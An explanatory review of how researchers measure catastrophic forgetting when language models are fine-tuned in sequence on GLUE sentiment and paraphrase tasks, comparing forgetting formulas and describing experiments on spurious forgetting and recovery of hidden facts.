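# Measuring forgetting in language models fine-tuned on a sequence of sentiment and paraphrase tasks

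## Sentiment and paraphrase tasks, and fine-tuning on them in sequence

Fine-tuning means training a language model on examples of one task after it has learned from a large body of general text. The task might be sentiment analysis, in which the model labels a review as favorable or unfavorable, or paraphrase detection, in which it labels two sentences as having the same meaning or not. When researchers fine-tune one model on several tasks in turn, its accuracy on the earlier tasks often falls. They call this catastrophic forgetting and study it in the field of continual (or lifelong) learning.

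To measure how far performance on an old task has fallen, a tester runs the task again after later fine-tuning and subtracts the new score from the earlier one. The result depends on the order of the tasks, how the tester puts the old questions to the model, and how the tester combines drops in score on tasks that have little in common.

### How fine-tuning works

Each training example pairs a text x with its correct label y. A training step computes the probability the model assigns to y, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) slightly to raise that probability. In *Progressive Prompts*, Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023) write the aim as maximizing the sum of log p(y | x) over the task's examples, with every weight free to change. Forgetting arises largely because this sum covers only the current task. During training on paraphrase detection, a change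 that helps that task a little counts as an improvement even if it makes the model much worse at sentiment analysis.

To predict a label, BERT, a 2018 model that many continual learning studies still use, needs an extra output layer that gives each class a score. Generative models such as T5 or the Qwen family write the label as a word. For instance, *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Haque, 2025) puts a movie-review sentence in square brackets and asks the model for "positive" or "negative".

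Many recent studies train only a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the working weight is W₀ + BA. In *ReCoLoRA* (Lu, 2026), standard LoRA trained about 7.7 million added weights for Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights.

Concern about forgetting is much older than these language models. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the addition sums that contain a one, then those that contain a two. By the end, the network had forgotten the first set. In their second experiment, which was closer to a classic study of human memory, the loss was again abrupt, though they might have expected it to be gradual. Roger Ratcliff found much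 the same in 1990 across networks of several types and sizes. French notes that McCloskey and Cohen's paper and Ratcliff's generally get the credit for bringing the problem to the field's attention.

*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn something new, and stability, the ability to retain what was already learned. A model that learned nothing from its second task would show no forgetting on its first, so a low forgetting score means little unless we also know how well the model learned the later tasks.

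### The tasks

Most of the tasks here come from GLUE, a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. They wanted to encourage models that share knowledge across tasks, and they trained models on the tasks jointly or separately. Later researchers trained models on them one after another. The examples below come from Hugging Face's GLUE reference page unless another source is named.

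Four datasets cover sentiment:

- **SST-2** (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in its two-label version) has sentences from movie reviews, labeled positive or negative. "Hide new secretions from the parental units" is a negative one.
- **Yelp** has reviews of businesses with ratings from one to five stars. A review that praises the food and complains about an hour's wait might carry three.
- **Amazon** uses the same five ratings for products. A kettle that broke within a week might earn one star.
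- **IMDB** has whole movie reviews, positive or negative. A paragraph that recommends a film despite its slow start would count as positive.

Two cover paraphrase:

- **MRPC** (the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) pairs sentences from online news. In one pair, both sentences report that a man named Amrozi accused his brother of distorting his evidence, and both mention that he called the brother "the witness". Only the word order differs, and the label is "equivalent".
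- **QQP** (Quora Question Pairs) pairs questions from the website Quora. One pair sets a question about the life of a math student beside a question about preparing for a language exam, and its label is "not duplicate".

Four more GLUE tasks turn up in the same sequences:

- **CoLA** asks whether a sentence is acceptable English; "Mickey looked up it", an example in *MosaicBERT* (2023), is not.
- **RTE** asks whether one text entails another. "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" does not entail that someone found them.
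- **QNLI** asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and a sentence about the dark tone of a Digimon series does not answer when the series began.
- **MNLI** asks whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. That cream skimming has two dimensions, product and geography, leaves open whether those two are what make it work.

| Task | Classes | Training examples | Validation examples | Share of commonest label | Usual metric |
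|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 67,349 | 872 | 51% | accuracy |
| MRPC | 2 | 3,668 | 408 | 68% (equivalent) | accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | 2 | 363,846 | 40,430 | 63% (not duplicate) | accuracy and F1 |
| CoLA | 2 | 8,551 | 1,043 | unbalanced | Matthews correlation |
| RTE | 2 | 2,490 | 277 | 53% | accuracy |
| QNLI | 2 | 104,743 | 5,463 | about 50% | accuracy |
| MNLI | 3 | 392,702 | 9,815 matched, 9,832 mismatched | about 33% | accuracy |

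The sizes come from Hugging Face, and the metrics and the shares for MRPC and QQP come from Wang and colleagues. The shares for SST-2 and RTE are the majority baselines in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020). Those for QNLI and MNLI are approximate because they come from *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), which uses its own splits. MNLI has two validation sets, one from the same genres of text as the training data ("matched") and one from different genres.

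The choice of metric affects how good a model appears. F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, how often the model is right when it answers "equivalent" and how many of the truly equivalent pairs it catches. A useless model that ignores the input and answers "equivalent" to every MRPC pair gets 68% accuracy and 81% F1, and the average of the two, which some papers report, is 75%. CoLA's Matthews correlation avoids this problem because it runs from −1 to 1 and gives 0 for uninformed guessing. But a CoLA score is then on a different scale from an SST-2 accuracy, which makes averaging them awkward.

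Validation size matters because sequence experiments mostly test on the validation sets. GLUE keeps some of its test labels private and scores submissions through a website, which is poorly suited to an experiment that needs new scores after every stage. Razdaibiedina and colleagues test on the available validation sets and hold out 500 training examples per class for validation. Some of these test sets are very small. RTE's has 277 examples, so each is worth 0.36 of a percentage point, and a model whose true accuracy is 85% will typically score about two points above or below that by chance. Lu tests on at most 1,000 examples per task, and at that size the typical error is roughly one point. A reported loss of a point or two on a single task, from a single run, could easily be due to chance.

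### The accuracy matrix

Researchers record a sequence experiment in an accuracy matrix, a table whose entry a(i,j) is the score on task j after training on task i. In each step of the sequence, called a stage, the model trains on one task, and the tester then fills in one row. The tester may also score the base model, which is the model before the first task, and record the results in row 0.

Here is part of one such matrix, filled in with scores from an experiment in *GeRe* (2025) that used a sequence of fifteen tasks. The rows and columns cover five of the first nine tasks: three sentiment tasks (Yelp, Amazon and SST-2), the paraphrase task QQP, and MNLI. They leave out IMDB, which comes just before SST-2, and three others. Scores are in percent.

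| After training on | Yelp | Amazon | MNLI | QQP | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 64.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon | 62.9 | 61.8 | – | – | – |
| MNLI | 59.6 | 58.0 | 83.9 | – | – |
| QQP | 62.8 | 58.3 | 77.3 | 83.6 | – |
| SST-2 | 61.8 | 57.4 | 74.3 | 81.7 | 96.0 |

Each row shows the model's scores at one point in training, and each column tracks the score on one task over time. The diagonal holds the score on each task just after the model trained on it. Every forgetting score summarizes the changes along the columns, which can hide a lot, as the Yelp column shows. Yelp accuracy is down five points after the MNLI stage, then regains about three by the end of the QQP stage, with two small tasks in between. An experimenter who stopped after MNLI would therefore report a much larger loss on Yelp than one who stopped after QQP.

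Papers differ in which cells of the table they fill. Lu tests only the tasks the model has already trained on, which leaves out row 0, the base model's accuracy, and everything above the diagonal. Haque includes row 0. Without it, one can't tell how much of the first SST-2 score came from fine-tuning and how much the model could already do, which may be a lot for a recent model. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) also need cells above the diagonal, because they work out whether earlier training helped with a task from the score on it just before its own stage. Papers presumably leave cells blank because filling them takes more test runs. For six tasks, the lower triangle takes 21 runs and the complete table with row 0 takes 42; for fifteen tasks, the figures are 120 and 240.

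### The sequences in use

*Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the sequence that much of the later work builds on. The sequence has five text classification datasets: AG News (4 classes of news story), Yelp (5 ratings), Amazon (5 ratings), DBpedia (14 classes of Wikipedia article) and Yahoo (10 classes of question). The original datasets differ a lot in size, so the team sampled 115,000 training and 7,600 test examples from each, for totals of 575,000 and 38,000. They also merged the Yelp and Amazon labels, reasoning that a star rating means much the same on both sites, leaving 33 classes instead of 38.

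The model, a BERT, trains on the data once, in one of four randomly chosen orders. It gets no task identity (which dataset an example comes from) in training or at test time, so it has to choose among all 33 classes for every text and can assign a restaurant review to a Yahoo question category. That error would be impossible if the test offered only the five star ratings. The sequence includes no paraphrase task, and it contains less novelty than its five dataset names suggest, because Yelp and Amazon share their labels and training on one is partly a rehearsal of the other.

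Razdaibiedina and colleagues built a longer sequence by keeping the five datasets and adding ten: MNLI, QQP, RTE and SST-2 from GLUE; WiC, CB, COPA, BoolQ and MultiRC from SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor; and IMDB. They made versions with 20, 200 and 1,000 training examples per class and fixed three task orders. Unlike de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, they give the model the task identity in both training and testing. Scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, even on the datasets they share.

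This 15-task benchmark has four sentiment tasks and one paraphrase task, QQP. In two of the three orders, QQP comes before all the sentiment tasks. In the third, the model trains on Yelp and Amazon, reaches QQP as its sixth task, and then returns to sentiment with IMDB and SST-2. So none of the three orders has the model learn sentiment, then paraphrase, and reach the final row without training on sentiment again.

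Sequences drawn from GLUE alone come closer to that case. Haque runs twelve open models through SST-2, MRPC, CoLA and MNLI. Lu trains four models of seven to eight billion weights on six tasks, in the order SST-2, MRPC, QNLI, RTE, QQP, MNLI, with 200 training steps per task. QQP therefore gets no more training than MRPC, although it has about a hundred times as many training examples. Lu chose GLUE because it is public, it is light enough for repeated runs on models of this size, and its tasks differ in format.

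All of these designs, or close relatives of them, were still in use in 2025 and 2026. The five-dataset sequence is now mostly used without Yelp, as Razdaibiedina and colleagues had already done in their T5 experiments. *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (Zhou, Wu and Wei, 2025) tests on a four-task "Standard" benchmark and the 15-task "Long" one, and *GeRe* follows the third of the 15-task orders exactly. Chen and colleagues describe the 15-task benchmark as widely adopted.

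*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes BERT on a sequence of four GLUE tasks, then extends the sequence to six. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) combines a GLUE sequence with a standard continual learning benchmark. After each stage, it also tests the model on BookCorpus, a collection of books used as a sample of the pretraining text.

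Some studies now go beyond short classification tasks. Zhou and colleagues also report results on TRACE, a set of eight tasks that includes code generation and mathematical reasoning. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on financial questions, pathology and science, with no sentiment or paraphrase task. The GLUE sequences remain the most direct evidence of how training on paraphrase affects earlier sentiment learning, because both Haque and Lu put SST-2 first and MRPC immediately after it.

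## Forgetting as a fall in accuracy on earlier tasks

Most researchers who run these sequences treat forgetting as a fall in test accuracy on earlier tasks. If a model scores 94% on SST-2 just after training on it and 90% two stages later, its forgetting on SST-2 is four percentage points.

### Why accuracy is the usual yardstick

People who use a model see only its answers. Suppose a shop fine-tunes its model for sorting customer reviews to spot duplicate questions as well, and then finds angry reviews filed under "positive". For the shop's purposes, the model has lost its old skill, even if traces of it remain in the weights.

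Accuracy is also easy to observe. A tester needs only labeled examples and the model's answers, so the same test works for BERT, for an eight-billion-weight model with LoRA, and for a model that a company offers only as a paid service. The test also doesn't depend on a theory of where a network stores its skills. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, note that researchers usually define a network's knowledge either by its input-output behavior or by its parameters (its weights). Weights alone are a poor measure of knowledge, because a large change to some of them may leave every answer unchanged.

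A single accuracy matrix also shows both learning, on its diagonal, and retention, down its columns. A reader with the whole matrix can therefore spot a method that avoids forgetting by barely learning anything.

Some losses are large enough to count as forgetting under any reasonable definition. In one experiment in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a Mistral model's accuracy on its old test prompts fell from 100% to 5.4% after it trained on a new task. When old examples were mixed into the new training, it fell only to 97.8%. Accuracy on the new task was about the same either way, at 92.4% and 93.8%. But many published losses are only a few percentage points, and at that size the choice of formula can change the result by half or more.

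### Four measures and their formulas

The matrix and most of the formulas come from research on image classification. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) observed that most earlier work reported only average performance across tasks. They tested their networks on all T tasks after every stage and computed the first three measures below. Chaudhry and colleagues added the forgetting score a year later.

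| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Final average | sum of a(T,j) over all T tasks, divided by T |
| Backward transfer | sum of a(T,j) − a(j,j) over tasks 1 to T−1, divided by T−1 |
| Forward transfer | sum of a(j−1,j) − b(j) over tasks 2 to T, divided by T−1 |
| Forgetting score | sum of r(j) − a(T,j) over tasks 1 to T−1, divided by T−1 |

Here r(j) is the reference score, the earlier score used to measure the loss on task j. If r(j) is a(j,j), the score just after training on task j, the forgetting score is backward transfer with the sign flipped. b(j) is a baseline for forward transfer, which measures how much earlier tasks help with a task the model hasn't trained on yet.

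Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also suggested testing more than once per stage, which gives the matrix more rows than there are tasks and makes each column a learning curve. Few of the language-model papers here do this, presumably because of the extra computation.

### A worked example

Take an invented model that trains on SST-2, then MRPC, then QQP. The scores are accuracies in percent.

| After training on | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP |
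|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (base model) | 93 | 70 | 75 |
| SST-2 | 94 | – | – |
| MRPC | 95 | 88 | – |
| QQP | 90 | 80 | 89 |

The final average is (90 + 80 + 89) / 3, or 86.3.

Between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence, accuracy fell from 94 to 90 on SST-2 and from 88 to 80 on MRPC. The average drop over these two earlier tasks is (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 points, so the forgetting score is 6.0 and backward transfer is −6.0. But SST-2 accuracy peaked at 95, after the model had trained on MRPC. Measured from that peak, the SST-2 drop is 5 points and the forgetting score is (5 + 8) / 2 = 6.5. Some papers divide by all three tasks instead, which gives forgetting scores of 4.0 and 4.3.

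| Reference score | SST-2 loss | MRPC loss | QQP loss | Divided by T−1 | Divided by T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after training | 4 | 8 | 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Best so far | 5 | 8 | 0 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Base model | 3 | −10 | −14 | −3.5 (SST-2 and MRPC only) | −7.0 |

So the same test results for one model can give a forgetting score anywhere from 4.0 to 6.5, even before any comparison with the base model.

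Compared with the base model's row, the final model is better at both paraphrase tasks and worse at sentiment, even though accuracy fell more on MRPC than on SST-2 by either of the usual reference scores. Training on MRPC had raised its accuracy by 18 points, and the model kept 10 of them. Training on SST-2 had raised its accuracy by only one point, and it fell by four points during the later stages, ending three points below the base model.

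Forward transfer needs two more cells, both above the diagonal. Suppose the model scored 72 on MRPC just before training on it, and 79 on QQP just before training on that. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used a randomly initialized network as the baseline, which makes little sense for a language model already pretrained on a large body of text. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) uses the base model instead. With that baseline, the gains are 2 and 4 points, and forward transfer is their average, 3.0.

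Other papers define forward transfer differently, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret a figure. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, the baseline is a model trained only on the task being scored. If such models scored 86 on MRPC and 88 on QQP, forward transfer would be −11.5. That formula compares a model that hasn't trained on the task with one that has, so the result will nearly always be negative, even when the earlier tasks helped. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) uses the same baseline but subtracts it from the score just after training on the task, which seems a fairer comparison and here gives +1.5. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) sensibly reports two versions under separate names, one against the base model and one against single-task models.

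### Which earlier score to count from

The score just after training on a task is the simplest reference, and it isolates the effect of the later stages. Chaudhry and colleagues objected that it leaves out the scores between that point and the final one. In their example, accuracy on the first of four tasks goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 as training proceeds. The final loss is 0.2 measured from the initial 0.7, but 0.3 measured from the peak of 0.8. They preferred the peak because it reflects the model's improvement on the task before it got worse.

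It is debatable whether that extra 0.1 counts as forgetting. The model gained it from training on a later task, rather than from the first task's own data, and lost it when trained on a still later one. But anyone who used the model at its peak saw its accuracy on the first task fall by 0.3.

As *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) sets out, the best-score version is always at least as large as the just-trained version when both use the same divisor, because a task's best score since its own stage can't be lower than its score just after that stage. The two are equal only if no task rises above its just-trained score before the end. Chance can account for part of the gap, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

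Authors also differ on which scores can count as the best. Chen and colleagues consider only scores from the task's own training stage onward. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, follow the 2018 formula and allow any stage before the last, including those before the model had trained on the task. Haque also includes the base model's score.

The earlier score chosen for comparison can determine whether a model appears to have forgotten a task at all. In *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) publish a full 15-by-15 matrix of scores for Qwen3-4B, with SST-2 as the eleventh task. The model scored 92 on SST-2 after the second stage, nine stages before training on it, but only 84 by the tenth. Training on SST-2 raised the score to 87. It later reached 90 and finished at 88.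 The loss on SST-2 is therefore −1 point (a gain) from just after training on it, 2 points from the best score since then, and 4 points from the best score at any stage. None of these figures is precise, because the test set has only 100 examples.

The 4-point version also includes damage from before the model trained on SST-2. The tester may want to measure that damage if the model could already classify sentiment, but it is odd to call it forgetting of the SST-2 stage.

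The definitions also differ, though less, in whether the final score can count as a task's best score. Lu, Haque and *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* include it, so no task can have a fall in accuracy below zero. Liang and colleagues leave it out and interpret a negative value as positive backward transfer. If one task improves by five points and another falls by five, their version can average to zero, while the others count only the fall.

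The base model's score is the natural reference for abilities the sequence never trains. Wang, Li and colleagues use it for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but they measure losses on the fine-tuning tasks against scores from just after training. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, use the base model's score for both the gain on the new task and the change in older abilities.

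### Which number to divide by

In a sequence of T tasks, only the T−1 before the last can be forgotten, so dividing by T−1 gives the average fall in accuracy on those tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues did this, and Liang and colleagues call their version of the score standard practice. Lu divides by T, and so does the formula that Wang, Li and colleagues print.

Dividing the score by T always makes it smaller than dividing by T − 1, by a third for three tasks, a sixth for six and a fifteenth for fifteen. Lu's figure for standard LoRA on Qwen3-8B, about 4.1 points over six tasks, would be 5.0 if divided by T − 1. The choice of divisor doesn't change rankings within one paper, but it can mislead anyone who compares a three-task result from one paper with a fifteen-task result from another.

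There is something to be said for dividing by T. The arithmetic then adds up:

final average = average score just after training − forgetting score

In the worked example, the diagonal averages 90.3 and the forgetting score is 4.0, so the final average is 90.3 − 4.0 = 86.3. If the forgetting score is averaged over T−1 tasks instead of T, a reader has to rescale it before subtracting.

| Source | Reference score | Divisor |
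|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and colleagues (printed formula) | just after training | T |
| *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (as backward transfer) | just after training | T−1 |
| Lu | best since the task's own stage | T |
| Chen and colleagues | best since the task's own stage | T−1 |
| Liang and colleagues | best after any stage before the last | T−1 |
| Haque | best at any point, base model included | none given |
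| Joshi and colleagues | base model | number of older abilities tested |

A paper's reported forgetting score may not match its printed formula. Wang, Li and colleagues report 6.0 for their own method, but applying their formula to the matrix they publish gives 4.8. Measuring the drop from each task's best score at any stage, and dividing by T−1, does give 6.0. For a rival method whose matrix they also publish, they report 9.0, while the printed formula gives 7.8 and the best-score version gives 9.1. Their method forgets three points less than the rival under both the reported scores and the printed formula, so the comparison still holds. However, the reported 6.0 would be a quarter too high in a table of losses measured from accuracy just after training.

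Haque gives a formula for each task's score but doesn't say how to combine the scores. The reported figures are presumably sums over the four tasks, because one model has a "learning" score of 1.12, and an average of accuracy gains can't exceed 1 when perfect accuracy is 1.

### The last task always scores zero

In the worked example, QQP shows no loss because it was the last task. Its score just after training and its final score are the same measurement, so the difference is zero for any model and any method, and doesn't measure how well the model would retain QQP. Lu points this out for his own score and adds that the score therefore depends on which task comes last, a problem for anyone comparing task orders.

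Dividing by T−1 leaves this zero out of the average, and dividing by T counts it as if the model had retained the task perfectly. Neither choice measures how well the model retains QQP, which would require training it on something else and then testing it on QQP again.

Measured forgetting depends heavily on where the task sequence ends. If the example stopped after the MRPC stage, MRPC would be the last task and would not count toward the measure, while accuracy on SST-2 would have risen from 94 to 95. Backward transfer would be +1.0, with no forgetting recorded. After one more stage, backward transfer is −6.0.

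Whether the last task shows zero forgetting depends on the reference score. If the reference is the base model's score, the last task can show a loss if fine-tuning made the model less accurate on it. Haque's version also allows this, because the best score it uses as the reference can be the base model's.

### Reading the score beside a measure of learning

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. Joshi and colleagues give a rate of zero as the limiting case, in which the model forgets nothing because it learns nothing. To guard against milder cases of this, they picked new tasks on which the base model had plenty of room to improve. By that standard, SST-2 is a doubtful choice for a recent model. In the worked example, the model could improve by at most seven points on it and gained one.

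In Lu's results, a LoRA variant called PiSSA forgot little on InternLM2.5-7B-Chat because it had hardly learned anything. Its average forgetting was 2.1 points, slightly better than standard LoRA's 2.4, but its final average accuracy was 52%, against 87% for LoRA. Because Lu divides by T, adding average forgetting to the final average gives the average of each task's best score since its own stage, which is 54% for PiSSA and 90% for LoRA. Always giving the most common label would score about 53% on those six tasks.

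The opposite mistake is to penalize a method for losing accuracy that another method never reached. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a single network on 20 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, backward transfer was −8 points and final average accuracy was 53%. With five passes, backward transfer was −40 points and final average accuracy was 43%. These figures imply that average accuracy just after training on each task rose from about 61% to 81%. The extra passes lowered final accuracy by only 10 points, while backward transfer fell by 32, because much of what the five-pass network forgot was accuracy that the one-pass network had never reached.

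Researchers measure learning in several ways. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* reports the average of the diagonal as learning accuracy, along with each task's gain over its score one stage earlier. Haque subtracts the base model's score from the best score. Chaudhry and colleagues measure intransigence, which is how far the score just after training falls below that of a reference model trained on all the data so far at once. They expected intransigence to rise as forgetting falls, which is the trade-off between stability and plasticity. The diagonal takes the least work, since any tester who fills in the matrix already has it.

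The final average combines learning and retention, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to use the finished model. When two models have similar final averages, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest choosing the one with higher backward and forward transfer. But if the final averages are equal, the model that forgot less must also have scored lower, on average, just after training on each task. Preferring that model makes sense if more tasks are coming, since it will probably retain its accuracy better. There seems to be little reason to prefer it if the sequence is over.

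Accepting slightly lower accuracy on a new task can prevent a much larger loss on earlier ones. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, keeping the method and data the same and changing only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per training step). The gentler setting scored 1.0 point lower on tool use but retained 9.3 points more on a set of older abilities such as coding and commonsense reasoning. A researcher who compared the settings by new-task accuracy alone would have chosen the one that caused more forgetting.

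Instead, they propose two ways to choose a setting. The first adds the gain on the new task to the change in the average of the older abilities and takes the setting with the highest total. The second sets a maximum acceptable loss and maximizes the gain within that limit. The first method treats a point gained on the new task as worth a point lost from the average of the older abilities, which may suit a single-purpose classifier well but a general assistant badly.

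## Forgetting as lost access to a skill the model still has

Suppose a model scores 94% on SST-2, then 60% after fine-tuning on two paraphrase tasks. It may have lost the ability to tell positive from negative sentences, or it may still have that ability but fail to use it when given an SST-2 prompt, perhaps because it now answers "equivalent". The accuracy matrix looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers use a recovery test, in which they try to restore the old skill with a different prompt or a brief retraining. If the skill returns after very little retraining, the model probably never lost it.

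### Changed prompts and probes

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found that a different prompt can bring back abilities that a fine-tuned model seems to have lost. They proposed that a language model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning skews this inference toward the new tasks. Because a prompt doesn't change the weights, any ability it brings out must already have been in the model, unless the prompt contains worked examples to learn from.

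*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of forgetting as lost access to psychologists of the 1960s, who distinguished what people have stored in memory from what they can retrieve. It also points to 1987 work in which Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut retrained a small neural network on some of its old associations and found that others came back too.

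Researchers can also look for a hidden skill with a probe, a small classifier (usually linear) trained on the model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites two probing studies of BERT. Wu and colleagues (2021) probed it layer by layer and found forgetting in the upper and middle layers. Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) reported that BERT resisted forgetting well during sequential fine-tuning.

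BERT classifies text through an added output layer, so a probe trained on its top layer is in effect a new output layer. If the probe classifies SST-2 reviews correctly and the original output layer doesn't, the activations still separate positive reviews from negative ones, but the original layer no longer fits them. However, the probe is also trained on labeled reviews, and BERT's activations probably separate positive from negative text fairly well before any fine-tuning, so the probe could succeed even if nothing from the SST-2 stage had survived.

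### An experiment with invented people

Zheng and colleagues got around this problem by testing facts that a model can't work out from other facts. They invented 200,000 people and gave each a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, nearly all picked at random. The experiment had three steps:

1. A randomly initialized model learned the biographies of 100,000 of these people from ordinary sentences.
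2. In the first fine-tuning task, it learned to answer questions about people from that group, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" It already had the facts, so only the question format was new.
3. In the second task, it learned to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared before.

Accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of the second task's 62,500 training steps. Zheng and colleagues thought it implausible that so much knowledge could vanish so fast. They retrained saved copies of the model from throughout training, each for one pass on half of the first task's questions, and tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps of the second task recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training recovered to 96%.

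The retraining can't have taught the model the facts in the test half, because other people's birthdays don't reveal Emley's. The birthdays span 200 years, with 28 possible days in each month, so a random guess has a one in 67,200 chance of being right. For a birth city, the chance is one in 200. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero after the retraining.

The published curves show the fall in first-token accuracy, here the probability the model gives to the first piece of the right answer, but show the recovery in exact match, which requires the whole answer. Exact match is generally harder, so the mismatch is unlikely to have exaggerated the recovery. After training on the second task, the model scored about 11% on the first by exact match.

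That gap between 11% and 96% makes it harder to compare methods for reducing forgetting. When the team froze the model's lowest layers during the second task, the final score on the first task rose from 11% to as much as 44%. The model trained without freezing still had nearly all the facts, so freezing must mainly have kept more of them accessible rather than quadrupled the number retained.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and summarize their view as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge", where alignment is the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task. The two behave more like factors in a product than terms in a sum, because the model scored 11% when it had nearly all the knowledge but little alignment.

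The collapse also occurred with other optimizers and learning rates, and when the second task involved answering two questions at once. It was weak when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people, and stronger with 2,000. A small second task may therefore do very little to block access to skills the model already has.

A more basic limit of the experiment is that the first fine-tuning task taught the model no facts, only how to answer questions about facts it already had. The researchers found that the first 150 steps of the second task moved the weights in nearly the same space of directions as the first task had, and concluded that those steps mostly undid the first task's alignment. So the model kept knowledge from pretraining but lost what the first task had taught it. Whether it kept the skill depends on whether the skill includes knowing how to answer.

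### How old facts disappear and come back

Palit and colleagues studied what hides the facts. In October 2026, they described a case in which hidden facts return without retraining on old material.

They trained a transformer on facts about two groups of 2,000 invented people each, A and B. For each kind of fact, they split the possible answers into two lists, one for each group. For instance, all of group A's hometowns came from one list of cities, and all of group B's came from the other. Then they fine-tuned the model on facts about 500 new people whose answers came only from group B's lists.

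Recall of group A had been perfect. In a model with the usual transformer layers, it dropped to 53% by step 30, climbed back to 93% even though group A never appeared in training again, and later sank to 75%. Palit and colleagues call these three phases collapse, recovery and erosion. Group B barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall declined slowly instead of collapsing.

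To find the cause, they built a much simpler model that behaves the same way. Each fact has an answer and a key, which stands for the person and the question. Part of every key is common to all facts, because the questions are so alike, and part is unique to the fact. The model turns a key into a hidden state (a list of numbers), normalizes that state (rescales it to a fixed length) as every transformer does, and scores each possible answer.

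**Collapse.** Training on a new fact changes the hidden state of every fact whose key resembles the new one. Because all the keys share a part, all the old hidden states move together:

rate of change of an old hidden state ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts)

Here α is the strength of the shared part. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the particular old fact, so every old fact gets the same shift. Early in fine-tuning, the errors on the new facts have one thing in common, which is that the answer should come from group B's list. The shared shift therefore raises the scores of group B's answers for everyone, including the people in group A.

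In an invented example of the effect, a person from group A has Boston as their hometown. Chicago is on the same list as Boston, and Denver is on group B's list. The model answers with the city that has the highest score.

| Stage | Boston | Chicago | Denver | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 9 | 5 | 4 | Boston |
| Collapse (shared shift adds 7 to Denver) | 9 | 5 | 11 | Denver |
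| Recovery (shift has shrunk to 1) | 9 | 5 | 5 | Boston |
| Erosion (this fact's own scores have changed) | 6 | 5 | 8 | Denver |

In the second row the model gives the wrong answer, but it still ranks Boston above Chicago. The model has kept the fact, and only answers from the other list rank above Boston.

**Recovery.** Normalization fixes the length of each hidden state, so a larger shared shift leaves less room for the part that identifies the individual fact. At first this helps the model with the new people, because the individual parts of their hidden states point to wrong answers. Once it has learned the new people one by one, those parts point to the right answers, and the shift gets in their way. Training then reduces the shift, for old and new facts alike. If s is the size of the shift and σ the size of the individual part, then

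ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ₁ − sγ₂) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of dimensions, γ₁ measures how far the shared direction favors the right answers for the new facts over the model's current predictions, and γ₂ measures the same for their individual parts. Only the bracket can change sign. At the start γ₂ is negative, so the shift grows. Later γ₁ is close to zero and γ₂ is positive, so it shrinks. Without normalization the γ₂ term disappears, and in the team's simulations the old facts then never came back.

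**Erosion.** Each old key also overlaps slightly, and roughly at random, with the unique parts of the new keys. These overlaps move each old hidden state in its own direction. No term in the equations reverses these movements, so they accumulate. In the last row of the table, Denver would still be ahead without the remaining shift of 1.

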